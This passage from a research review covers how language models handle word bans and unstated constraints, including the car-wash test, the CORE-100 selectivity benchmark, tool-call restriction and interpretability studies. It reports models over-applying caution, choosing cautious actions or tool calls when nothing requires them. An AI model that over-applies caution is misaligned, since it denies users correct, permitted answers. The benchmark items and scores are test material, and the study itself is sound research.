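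The same caution applies to gpt-oss-20b. Its forbidden words were rarely more likely after short filler than after the longest filler. This could mean that the ban worked well at first and then wore off, or it could be case B, where the word is more likely under the ban than in the neutral prompt.

Comparing the ban with a neutral prompt at the same filler length would remove these differences in text and distance. If the word had the same probability under both prompts after the longest filler, that would also support using the long-filler value as a natural baseline, at least for that length. But the suppression score can't separate the effect of prohibiting the word from the effect of mentioning it, because the neutral prompt does neither. A negative score could therefore come from contextual entrainment alone.

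### A recoverable concept is not a likely word

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect*, Ramnauth and Scassellati asked whether a forbidden concept remains detectable inside the model. They wrote 136 short tasks covering 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and white bears, and gave each task in the five versions described earlier. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity *h* and estimate how likely it is that the text evokes a given concept:

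$$f(h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(v \cdot h + b))}$$

The weights *v* and the constant *b* come from training on examples that do or do not evoke the concept. A score near 1 means the concept is easy to recover from the activity.

Ramnauth and Scassellati generally found that a concept was most recoverable when the prompt mentioned it, somewhat less when the prompt forbade it, and much less when it was absent. The strongest version of the white bear effect predicts instead that a concept would be more recoverable when forbidden than when mentioned. The order they found also held in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, which they tested with bans on a paraphrase such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". There were exceptions in some early layers, which process the text first.

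The table shows probe scores for Llama-3.1-8B, based on activity at the tokens associated with the concept. The last column is the share of replies that named the concept. For the ban, this share is an upper limit, calculated from the 33 of 408 replies that were missing after filtering out replies that named the concept.

| Prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 32 | Replies naming the concept |
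|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.219 | 0.073 | 0.140 | 0.258 | 10.0% |
| Concept forbidden | 0.802 | 0.883 | 0.830 | 0.846 | at most 8.1% |
| Concept requested | 0.802 | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.870 | 48.3% |

Recoverability is a poor guide to what the model will write. At layer 32, forbidden and requested concepts scored almost the same, but replies named the concept about six times as often when the prompt requested it. Forbidding the concept made it far more recoverable than leaving it out of the prompt did, but no more likely to be named in the reply.

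Much of it may reflect the wording of the prompt. Layer 0 holds the model's representation of the individual tokens before any processing, and the score there is already 0.802 for both the ban and the request. The paraphrased bans show that the prompt doesn't have to name the word, but a paraphrase also conveys the concept.

Even a model that follows a ban perfectly needs an internal record of what is forbidden. Suppose one entry of *h* is 1 when the prompt forbids "Paris" and 0 otherwise, and the list of weights *w* for "Paris" has −4 at that entry. A probe could use this entry to detect the ban every time, and the same entry would lower the logit of "Paris" by 4. The probe's weights *v* are separate from the token's weights *w*, so when the probe score is high, the logit may rise, fall or stay the same.

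*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested whether models could write stories without revealing a secret word they had been given. The word never appeared in any story, but models with at least 12 billion parameters often leaked it through their choice of themes. The leakage rate was 83–84% in two model families, whereas models with 3 or 8 billion parameters did not leak the word. The secret influenced the larger models' writing without making the word itself a likely choice.

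### What would establish priming

To show that a prohibition makes a word more likely, a tester needs to compare it with two other prompts, one that never mentions the word and one that mentions it without forbidding it, such as "The word Paris has five letters". Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.001 with no mention, 0.03 with the neutral mention and 0.005 with the ban. The word is then five times as likely with the ban as with no mention, but only one sixth as likely as with the neutral mention. Naming the word raised its probability, and forbidding it reversed part of that increase.

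| Score of the word under the ban | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below both controls | The prohibition more than offsets any effect of the mention |
| Above no mention, below neutral mention | The mention raises the score and the prohibition removes part of the rise |
| Above no mention, equal to neutral mention | The mention raises the score and the prohibition has no effect |
| Above both controls | The prohibition itself raises the score |

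Only the last row shows that the instruction works in the wrong direction, and none of the three experiments with bans tests for it. Rana used a control without the word, and Mann and colleagues used long filler for their reported values. Ramnauth and Scassellati used a prompt that mentioned the word, but it was a request, "Include white bear in the description", which should itself raise the word's score. A ban could raise the score above that of a neutral mention and still fall short of a request.

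*How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) reports that people under time pressure blurt out a word more often when trying to suppress it than when asked to concentrate on it. But Wegner also notes that such effects are often small and that producing them in experiments often requires time pressure or distraction.

The tester should also average over all prompts, not only the failures. Among Rana's prompts with a baseline probability below 0.2, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes. The average over all 1,004 prompts was a rise of about 0.01. Priming may have been strong on some prompts, but the ban barely changed how often the word would appear across the group.

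The prompt without a mention is the right control for a developer deciding whether to include a ban. If the word is more likely with the ban than without it, deleting the ban will reduce violations, whether the mention or the prohibition caused the rise. The neutral-mention control is relevant when the prompt has to contain the word anyway, for example because the user's question includes it. A prohibition may then help, even if it would backfire in a prompt that did not otherwise name the word.

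## Constraints that are implied and not stated

A question can rule out an answer without saying so. In the best-known example, from early 2026, a user who wants to wash a car tells the model that the car wash is 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be at the car wash, so the sensible answer is to drive, but the model must infer this. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the example to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author tried four chatbots and got "walk" from all of them.

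Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Only 11 chose "drive" on the first attempt, and only five chose it in all ten further attempts. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive". Most of the wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 meters and the fuel saved by walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes this as salience bias, in which a number in the question outweighs an unstated requirement.

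Some right answers had no better reasoning than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar model correctly answered "drive" on its first attempt, on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Its next ten answers contained the same argument but all concluded "walk".

As with a forbidden word, neither answer shows how the need for the car affected the model's scores. To find out, we again need the scores and a control question.

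### Scoring the choice at 14 distances

An experiment in 2026 did this with seven open-weight models: five Qwen models from Alibaba, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers started each reply with "Final:" and read the probability of the two answers at that point, adding up the different spellings of each. The score is

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

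This works like a logit difference between two named answers, and a positive score favors walking.

The researchers tested 14 distances to the car wash, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and averaged the results over five phrasings at each distance. As a control, they asked the same models about a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car.

If the need for the car governs the decision, *s* should stay below 0 at every distance, because walking to a car wash is as useless at 10 meters as at 10 kilometers. If the model merely weighs that need against the distance, the car-wash curve should look like the coffee-shop curve moved down by some amount *k*:

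$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - k$$

A model of the second kind switches to recommending driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for coffee, but may still recommend walking when the car wash is close. If the difference between the two errands doesn't affect the model's recommendation, *k* is about 0.

| Model | *s* for coffee at 10 m | *s* for car wash at 10 m | First distance favoring "drive" to the car wash | Average shift, in nats | Correlation of the curves |
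|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km | −10.1 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m | −4.9 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m | −7.1 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km | −2.9 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km | −2.4 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km | −2.0 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m | −2.5 | 0.92 |

The results fit the second prediction much better than the first. When asked about a car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six phrasings. The scores of all six still moved towards driving, so the errand had an effect that their answers alone did not reveal. The shift was largest in Qwen3-4B, where the ratio of walking to driving fell by a factor of about 24,000. The model still failed because its preference for walking to a nearby coffee shop was larger than this shift.

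GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favor driving at 100 meters, but its shift was not unusually large. At 10 meters its score fell by 3.0 nats, compared with 3.7 in Qwen3.5-27B, which failed. GPT-OSS-120B passed because its initial preference for walking was weak. If "walk" and "drive" are the only options, its probability of walking fell from 71% to 11%, while that of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 99.8% to 92%. Measured in probability, GPT-OSS-120B appears to have responded far more strongly, even though its shift in nats was smaller.

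Results on other questions suggest that GPT-OSS-120B's success was fragile. For a trip to replace a flat tire, its average shift was only 0.5 nats, and it favored walking when the tire shop was 10 meters away. In Wunderlich's test, it chose "drive" in one of ten attempts. That test used a different wording and distance and asked for the model's reasoning, so any of these could explain the different result.

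The distance sweep also covered the tire shop and a gas station. Including the car wash, there were 21 combinations of model and errand, and the average shift was towards driving in all of them. The smallest shift, 0.2 nats for Qwen3.5-27B and the tire shop, came closest to the pattern expected of a model that ignores the errand.

They then masked parts of the car-wash question. Masking the distance changed the score 1.3 to 37 times as much as masking the purpose of the trip, depending on the model. The ratio also depended on what replaced the masked words. When vaguer phrases replaced them, masking the purpose changed GPT-OSS-120B's score more than masking the distance did.

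### Limits of the two predictions

Two highly correlated curves rise and fall together, but the distance between them can vary. If one curve were exactly half as steep as the other, the correlation would still be 1. In Qwen3-8B the correlation was 0.97, but the gap was 8.8 nats at 10 meters and averaged 4.9 over all distances. It is therefore only approximately right to picture a single curve that moves down as a whole.

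Staying on the correct side at every distance doesn't prove that a constraint governs the decision either, because a large enough shift would produce the same result. Another sweep, with six of the models, varied the price at a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed. Five of the six rejected that business at every price from $0 to $500, but their scores still tended to follow the price much as they did in the control question, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.93.

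A more basic objection is that the coffee shop differs from the car wash in more than whether the customer needs a car. The car-wash question contains the word "car", which may make "drive" more likely by association. People also usually drive to car washes and often walk to get coffee. These associations could explain some of the shift, and the experiment can't show how much. It shows that the errand affected the scores of the six failing models, but not that the need for the car did.

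A better control would keep the car wash and remove only the need for the car. The Heuristic Override Benchmark, an earlier set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions, includes a question like this, in which the user wants to pick up a gift card from the counter of a car wash five minutes away, so walking is fine. But the benchmark's constraint-free prompts differed from the originals by an average of ten words, so other changes in wording could easily have affected the answers.

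### Paired questions and selectivity

CORE-100 is a stricter set of questions from the team that ran the distance sweep. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions, one where a hidden constraint applies and one where it does not, and their lengths differ by at most two words. Human raters had to prefer one action when the constraint was present and the other when it was absent, and two auditors checked that only the intended fact had changed.

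The scenarios cover four kinds of constraint besides cases like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. The chosen means may be unable to do the job, as when someone plans to carry a sofa home on foot. A precondition may not be met, a business may not offer the service, or it may be closed.

In each scenario, the *cautious* action is the one that the constraint would require if it applied, such as driving to the car wash. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the share of replies that choose it when the constraint is present and *p*<sub>R</sub> the share that choose it when the constraint is absent, then selectivity is

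$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always chooses the cautious action gets every constraint-present question right. Its *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> are both 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as for a model that never chooses that action. Its accuracy averaged over both versions is 50%. A model that chooses the cautious action only when the constraint applies has a selectivity of 1.

In July 2026 the researchers tested ten models and sampled seven replies to each prompt. The table shows the results, with selectivity calculated from the two shares.

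| | Cautious action, constraint present | Cautious action, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
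| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |

The figures for people are somewhat optimistic, because the same ratings decided which scenarios went into the set.

All ten models did better when the constraint was present than when it was absent, so each model's accuracy on constraint-present questions alone was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than its average over both versions. Counting only those questions also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on them with a perfect score, but fourth on selectivity.

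The same model can make both kinds of error. GPT-5.4 usually chose the right action in both versions of 63 scenarios. In 29 others it usually took the cautious action without the constraint, and in eight it usually failed to take it with the constraint. Most failures to apply a constraint involved things that had to be at the destination. In those 16 scenarios, when the cautious action was needed, GPT-5.4 took it 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Both models took it every time for three of the other four kinds of constraint.

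CORE-100 also has a version of each question that states the constraint outright, and another that adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and form. Compared with adding the irrelevant clause, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. These models can evidently act on the constraint when the prompt states it, so at least some of their errors come from failing to infer it or take it into account. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the same distinction in the internal activity of two models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*.

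### A general lean and the effect of a constraint

Selectivity shows when a model always picks the same action, but it is a difference between probabilities, so a given change in log-odds affects it less when those probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose the log-odds of the cautious action are *b* when the constraint is absent and *b* + *u* when it is present. Here *b* is the model's general lean towards caution and *u* is the effect of the constraint. The table shows what happens if a new system prompt adds 2 nats to *b* and leaves *u* unchanged.

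| | *b* | *u* | Cautious action, constraint present | Cautious action, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −1 | 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| New prompt | +1 | 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |

The constraint's effect on the scores is 2 nats in both rows. Accuracy on constraint-present questions nevertheless rises from 73% to 95%, so someone who tests only those questions may wrongly conclude that the model has learned to notice the constraint. Selectivity falls by half, which accurately reflects the many extra mistakes the model makes when the constraint is absent, but does not mean that the constraint affects the scores less. Where token scores are available, a tester should report *u* alongside selectivity.

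Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, make a similar separation for models that have to decide whether to act. They borrow two measures from signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the model separates cases that call for action from cases that do not. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant it is to act in general:

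$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

*H* is the rate at which the model acts in cases that call for action, and *F* is the rate at which it acts in cases that don't. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal distribution.

Some of their questions pair the same tool with opposite situations. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. If the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No" is the same for both rooms, the model is ignoring the state of the room. If it answers "Yes" both times but the difference is larger for the dry room, it is taking the state into account but is biased toward "Yes". In either case the model gives the same answer for both rooms, so the text alone doesn't show whether it used the state of the room.

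### Prompts that appear to help

Attempts to fix the car-wash failure show why the second version of the question matters. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, 20 times under each of several system prompts. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving. It recommended driving 85% of the time when the prompt made it write out the situation, task, action and result before answering, but only 30% of the time when the prompt instead gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway.

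Some evidence suggests that the structured prompt worked by making the requirement explicit. In all 17 successful replies, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it framed the task around the person. But Jo never asked about an errand that didn't need a car, so the experiment can't rule out that the prompt also made the model recommend driving too often.

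The benefit also depended on the surrounding text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the structured prompt succeeded in all 100 trials when used alone. Inside two longer prompts written for a real product, it succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

The CORE-100 study tested four general prompts on both versions of its questions, using GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions for success, break the goal into steps, or imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing. The study treated the last prompt as a special case because it hints at the comparison under test. Across the 12 combinations of the other three prompts and the four models, only one improvement in selectivity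 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It was a small gain of 0.041, found when DeepSeek R1 was asked to break the goal into steps.

Several prompts increased unnecessary caution, an error that a test with only constraint-present questions would miss. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy on those questions almost unchanged, but made it choose the cautious action about 5 percentage points more often when the constraint was absent. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine a missing resource raised the rate of this error by 31 percentage points and lowered the model's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, while its accuracy on constraint-present questions fell by only 0.3 points.

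Li and colleagues found much larger harm when they tried the same four kinds of prompt on ten models. In all 40 combinations of prompt and model, the accuracy gap between questions with the constraint and questions without it widened by 28 to 65 percentage points. Accuracy on questions with the constraint changed by −8 to +11 points. No prompt in either experiment reliably made models more selective, but the amount of over-application seems to depend heavily on the questions and on how researchers collect and score the answers.

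Scoring alone can make a model appear to over-apply a constraint. In CORE-100, GPT-5.4 graded some of the replies using a description of the scenario that mentioned the constraint. On questions where the constraint was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the description covered only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no such errors.

### Deciding when not to call a tool

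Models that act as agents often have to choose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. The unstated constraint is that the tool has to suit the request. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that six models usually chose correctly when a request needed a tool but were much less accurate when it did not. The paper attributes this to a constant offset in favor of calling, which plays the same role as the lean *b* above.

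Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested a common way of making small models call tools correctly. Software restricts the reply to a fixed list of options, here the names of ten tools and "None". Lee used 200 user requests, each in two versions. One version listed a suitable tool among the ten, and the other listed ten unsuitable tools, so the right answer was "None". Lee gave the requests in English and Korean to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table compares unrestricted replies of up to 256 tokens with restricted ones.

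| Model and language | Correct when no tool fits | Correct when a tool fits | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 43.0% | −6.2 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% → 63.5% | 18.5% → 38.5% | +9.8 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 45.0% | −7.7 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% → 48.5% | 30.9% → 41.0% | −7.2 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 72.5% | +25.4 |
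| 4B, Korean | 58.2% → 59.7% | 6.0% → 68.7% | +32.1 |

An evaluator who tested only requests with a suitable tool would see an improvement in all six rows. When no tool was suitable, accuracy fell in five rows, and in three rows the loss outweighed the gain. In the two smaller models, the restriction raised the share of replies that named a tool when none was suitable by 17 to 24 percentage points. These results are consistent with a shift towards calling tools, which would increase both correct and unwarranted calls.

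The 4-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation. When no tool was suitable, it named one less often under the restriction. Its unrestricted replies often mentioned several tools, which Lee counted as wrong, and the restriction forced it to give just one. Most of its large gain therefore came from clearer output.

Lee separated some of these effects with a third condition, in which the model could write anything but had to stop at the end of the first line. For the smallest model in Korean, when no tool was suitable, stopping early lowered accuracy by 20.0 points and adding the restriction raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the unrestricted and restricted replies would show a change of −0.5 points and miss both effects. Across all the models, the restriction corrected 698 replies that had been wrong in the stop-early condition, 545 of which had contained no readable answer. However,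 in four of the six rows, accuracy without a suitable tool was still lower with the restriction than with stopping early alone.

The two versions of each request were less closely matched than those in CORE-100. They listed entirely different tools, and only the version with no suitable tool included two worked examples with the answer "None". The percentages are therefore directly comparable within a column, where only the restriction differed, but not between columns. The restriction is also a form of blocking, so these results describe the model and the restriction together, not a change in the model's own preferences.

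Dong and colleagues shifted the preferences themselves. They added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of five models to make them readier to act, then tested them on 600 questions about whether to call a tool. Mistral-24B went from calling a tool in 37% of cases to 55%, its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy dropped by 3.2 percentage points. On the humidifier-style questions, such changes moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Whether a push towards acting raises or lowers accuracy then depends mostly on whether the model had been acting too rarely or too often.

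## Evidence from inside the network

A language model's final scores show how likely each word is, but not how the model computed them. Suppose "Paris" has the same log-odds under a ban on "Paris" as under a control ban on "violin". This counts as ignoring the ban, but it could have several causes. Information about the ban may never have reached the position where the model answers, or may have reached it without affecting the scores. One part of the model may also have lowered the score of "Paris" while another raised it by the same amount. When the score does fall, the output doesn't show which part of the model lowered it, or whether that part would have done so without a ban.

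Researchers can examine the values that an open-weight model computes between receiving the prompt and outputting a word. They mostly use four methods: the logit lens, direct logit attribution, activation patching and linear probes.

### How a score builds up

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token there, called the embedding. Every layer adds two more lists to it. Attention produces one of them from information at this and earlier positions, using several units called heads that work side by side. A feed-forward network produces the other from the numbers at this position alone. After *L* layers the state is the sum

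$$h^{(L)} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where *e* is the embedding, *a* the attention output and *f* the feed-forward output. The model rescales this total, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by each token's fixed list *w* to get the logits. A logit is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from each component. The table gives invented contributions for a two-layer model in which a ban lowers the logit of "Paris" from 10 to 6.

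| Contribution to the logit of "Paris" | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, attention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, feed-forward | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Layer 2, attention | 1 | −1 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The *logit lens* treats an unfinished state as if it were the final one. Researchers take the state after layer *ℓ*, apply the final normalization and compute probabilities in the usual way:

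$$P^{(\ell)}(t) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W \operatorname{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)_t$$

*W* holds the lists *w* for all tokens. In the example, the lens would show no difference between the two prompts after layer 1 and a large difference after layer 2. At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's real output, so comparing the two is a useful check. Rana had to correct an error that this check can catch: the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* applied the normalization twice at the last layer.

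The lens shows when the output step can decode a word from the network's state. It can't show that information is absent, because an early layer may hold it in a form that only later layers convert into a score for "Paris". In the example, the state after layer 1 could already contain a record of the ban without affecting that word's logit.

*Direct logit attribution* computes the separate rows of the table. For a component with output *o*, the contribution to the logit of token *t* is

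$$\frac{\gamma \odot o}{\operatorname{rms}(h^{(L)})} \cdot w_t$$

where *γ* is a fixed list of scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and rms is the root mean square of the final state. The method uses the rescaling from the actual run and treats it as fixed, so that the contributions add up to the final logit.

Attribution shows which components directly raised or lowered the word, but not why. In the table, attention and the feed-forward network in layer 2 each account for 2 points of the drop. But the feed-forward network's input has already been changed by attention, so the attention output may have caused all 4 points.

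### Activation patching

Finding the cause requires changing something inside the model. In activation patching, researchers

1. run the model on one prompt, such as the question without a ban, and save its internal values;
2. run it on a second prompt, such as the question with the ban, and overwrite some of the values with the saved ones;
3. compare the target's score with its score in the unaltered second run;
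4. repeat this for other layers, positions or components.

In the example, researchers could copy the layer 2 attention output from the run without the ban into the run with it. If the feed-forward contribution then rises from 5 back to 7, the attention output caused the whole drop. If it stays at 5, the feed-forward network must have received the information by another route.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying values from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests whether those values are enough to produce the behavior. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behavior depends on the values being replaced.

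Either test can miss a component that matters. Suppose the model lowers "Paris" only when one component signals a ban and another signals that the banned word is the likely answer. Copying only one of these signals into a run without a ban will change nothing, although the model needs both. Or suppose that two components can each lower the word alone. Disabling one will then have no effect, because the other still lowers it. Some models also have backup components that become active only when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

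A patch also carries over the influence of everything that fed into the copied values. Patching the whole state at the last layer and the answering position reproduces the first run's output, so a large effect there only confirms that the two prompts produce different outputs.

### Linear probes

Ramnauth and Scassellati used classifiers called linear probes to look for forbidden concepts in the model's state. Linear probes can also test for other information there, such as whether the word a prompt bans is the likely answer or a different word.

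A probe can recover information that has little effect on what the model writes. It may also detect a different property from the intended one, such as length, if the prompts in one group are usually longer. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

### How Llama-2 avoided a forbidden answer

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used several of these methods to study a word ban in Llama-2. The model is now several generations old, but few later studies have analysed a word ban in as much detail. They told the model to answer truthfully in one word without saying a forbidden word, then gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "The mother tongue of Annick Alane is". For each statement, they wrote three prompts that differed only in the forbidden word, which was the correct answer ("French"), a wrong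 answer of the same kind ("Tamil") or an unrelated word ("leaf").

In the version with 7 billion parameters, forbidding the correct answer rather than an incorrect one divided the correct answer's odds by more than 1,000 on average (a drop of about 7 nats in log odds). The average drops correspond to a factor of about 18,000 in the 13-billion version and about 6,000 in the 70-billion version.

These figures do not show how well bans work in general, because Wang and colleagues kept only facts on which the ban had a strong effect. The model had to give the correct answer with a probability above 50% under both of the other bans, and forbidding that answer had to cut its odds at least 100-fold. This filter suits a study of how suppression works, but it removes the cases in which the model ignored the ban.

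To find the source of the drop, they split the smallest model's final state into a sum of 1,057 parts: the embedding and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward networks. They started from a run that forbade an incorrect answer and replaced one part with its value from the run that forbade the correct answer. The change in the correct answer's log-odds measured that part's importance. They made the replacement only in the final sum, so it did not affect the other parts.

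Replacing the 35 most important parts together (28 attention heads and 7 feed-forward networks) lowered the correct answer as much as replacing all 1,057. In the two larger models, this took 36 and 34 parts. Some of the remaining parts also mattered, because they raised the forbidden word and so made the total effect of all 1,057 smaller than that of the suppressing parts alone. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a small set of components can seem to explain a whole behavior when it leaves out the ones that work against it. The test would also miss parts that influence the answer only by feeding information to the 35.

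### Suppressing the word that attention finds

The most important attention heads tended to attend to the forbidden word in the instruction. The top ten gave it 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. The most important heads also tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to. Together, these tendencies can suppress a forbidden word by locating it in the prompt and lowering its score.

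However, the heads did not all work this way. The most important one gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, but another of the top twelve gave it only 0.04%. The top heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer, so they must have received some information about the question as well as the ban. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determined even one head's attention, and described the mechanism as closer to a set of messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm.

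The wrong answers fit suppression, in which the model pushes down the forbidden answer and its variants but does little to find a better one. When the correct answer was forbidden, the model usually gave the next most likely answer that was not a near-duplicate. For example, if its top answers under a different ban were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", in that order, it answered "Tennis" when "Football" was forbidden. "Tennis" obeys the ban but is false, and the instruction also asked for a truthful answer.

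Wang and colleagues then used what they had learned about the heads to make the model suppress a word that wasn't forbidden. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and forbade the irrelevant word "floor". The model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When they changed "an obedient assistant" in the prompt to "an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

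To check that the suppressing components were responsible, the researchers copied the outputs of some of these components from the original run into the altered one. The last column of the table is calculated from the probabilities they reported.

| Run | Probability of "California" | Log-odds | Share of the drop undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.3% | 3.26 | |
| "from California" added | 17.7% | −1.54 | 0% |
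| Top suppressing head restored | 37.3% | −0.52 | 21% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% | 0.40 | 40% |
| Three heads and four feed-forward networks restored | 94.3% | 2.81 | 91% |

Adding two words divided the odds of "California" by about 120, and seven components accounted for most of the effect. Mentioning a word usually makes it more likely, but here it made "California" less likely, because heads that normally act on the forbidden word acted on "California", which the prompt never forbade. A tester who found these heads lowering "California" could easily have concluded that the model was following an instruction.

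The experiment used a few hand-designed prompts, so it shows that such misfires are possible but not how common they are. The same change worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, where "California" started at 93.91% and "Sure thing!" became the top answer. It failed on the largest model, but Wang and colleagues had not analyzed that model's heads in the same detail and did not rule out that a different prompt would work. They also do not report what "from California" does in a prompt with no ban, so the misfire might require a prohibition, even one on an irrelevant word, or the heads might lower "California" whenever the prompt mentions it.

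### Where bans succeed and fail in Qwen2.5

Rana's 2,500 prompts include both successful and failed bans, so they allow a comparison that the filtered facts of Wang and colleagues do not. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. With the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 in every group of prompts, then rose steeply in layers 22 to 27.

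Without the ban, the curves for failures and successes with similar baseline probabilities were almost identical. With the ban, the forbidden word's probability kept rising in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell. Rana sorted the prompts by their final answers, so some difference at the last layer was inevitable. The late separation between the groups and the rise and fall in the successes are more informative.

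Attention did not explain why the model failed on some prompts and succeeded on others. Among prompts with a baseline probability of at least 0.8, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. The model attended more to the word than to the prohibition in 89.6% of all failures and 92.6% of successes.

Direct logit attribution gives the following contributions for the last layer, again with the ban in place and for words with a baseline probability of at least 0.8.

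| Contribution of layer 27 to the forbidden word's logit | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.18 | −0.78 |
| Feed-forward network | +9.66 | +12.43 |

Attention lowered the word's score in both groups, and the feed-forward network raised it in both. The two groups differ by 0.40 in the attention row and by 2.77 in the feed-forward row, so the feed-forward network accounts for most of the gap at this layer. Without the ban, each component's contribution was nearly the same in the two groups.

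The feed-forward network pushes less strongly toward the forbidden word when a ban succeeds, but this doesn't show that bans fail because the network overpowers them. The network works on a state that attention has already altered, so its weaker push in the successes may itself result from information that attention brought in from the ban. Rana also gives contributions only for the forbidden word, not for competing words. If the network raised all the logits more in the failures, some of the gap between failures and successes would not affect the probabilities.

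### What patching adds

Rana therefore patched 250 of the prompts, half of them failures. At the position where the model answers, Rana replaced the state after one layer with the state from the run without a ban, then ran the remaining layers. The table shows how much this changed the probability of the forbidden word.

| State replaced after | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–17 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
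| Layers 18–19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Layers 20–23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| Layers 24–25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| Layers 26–27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

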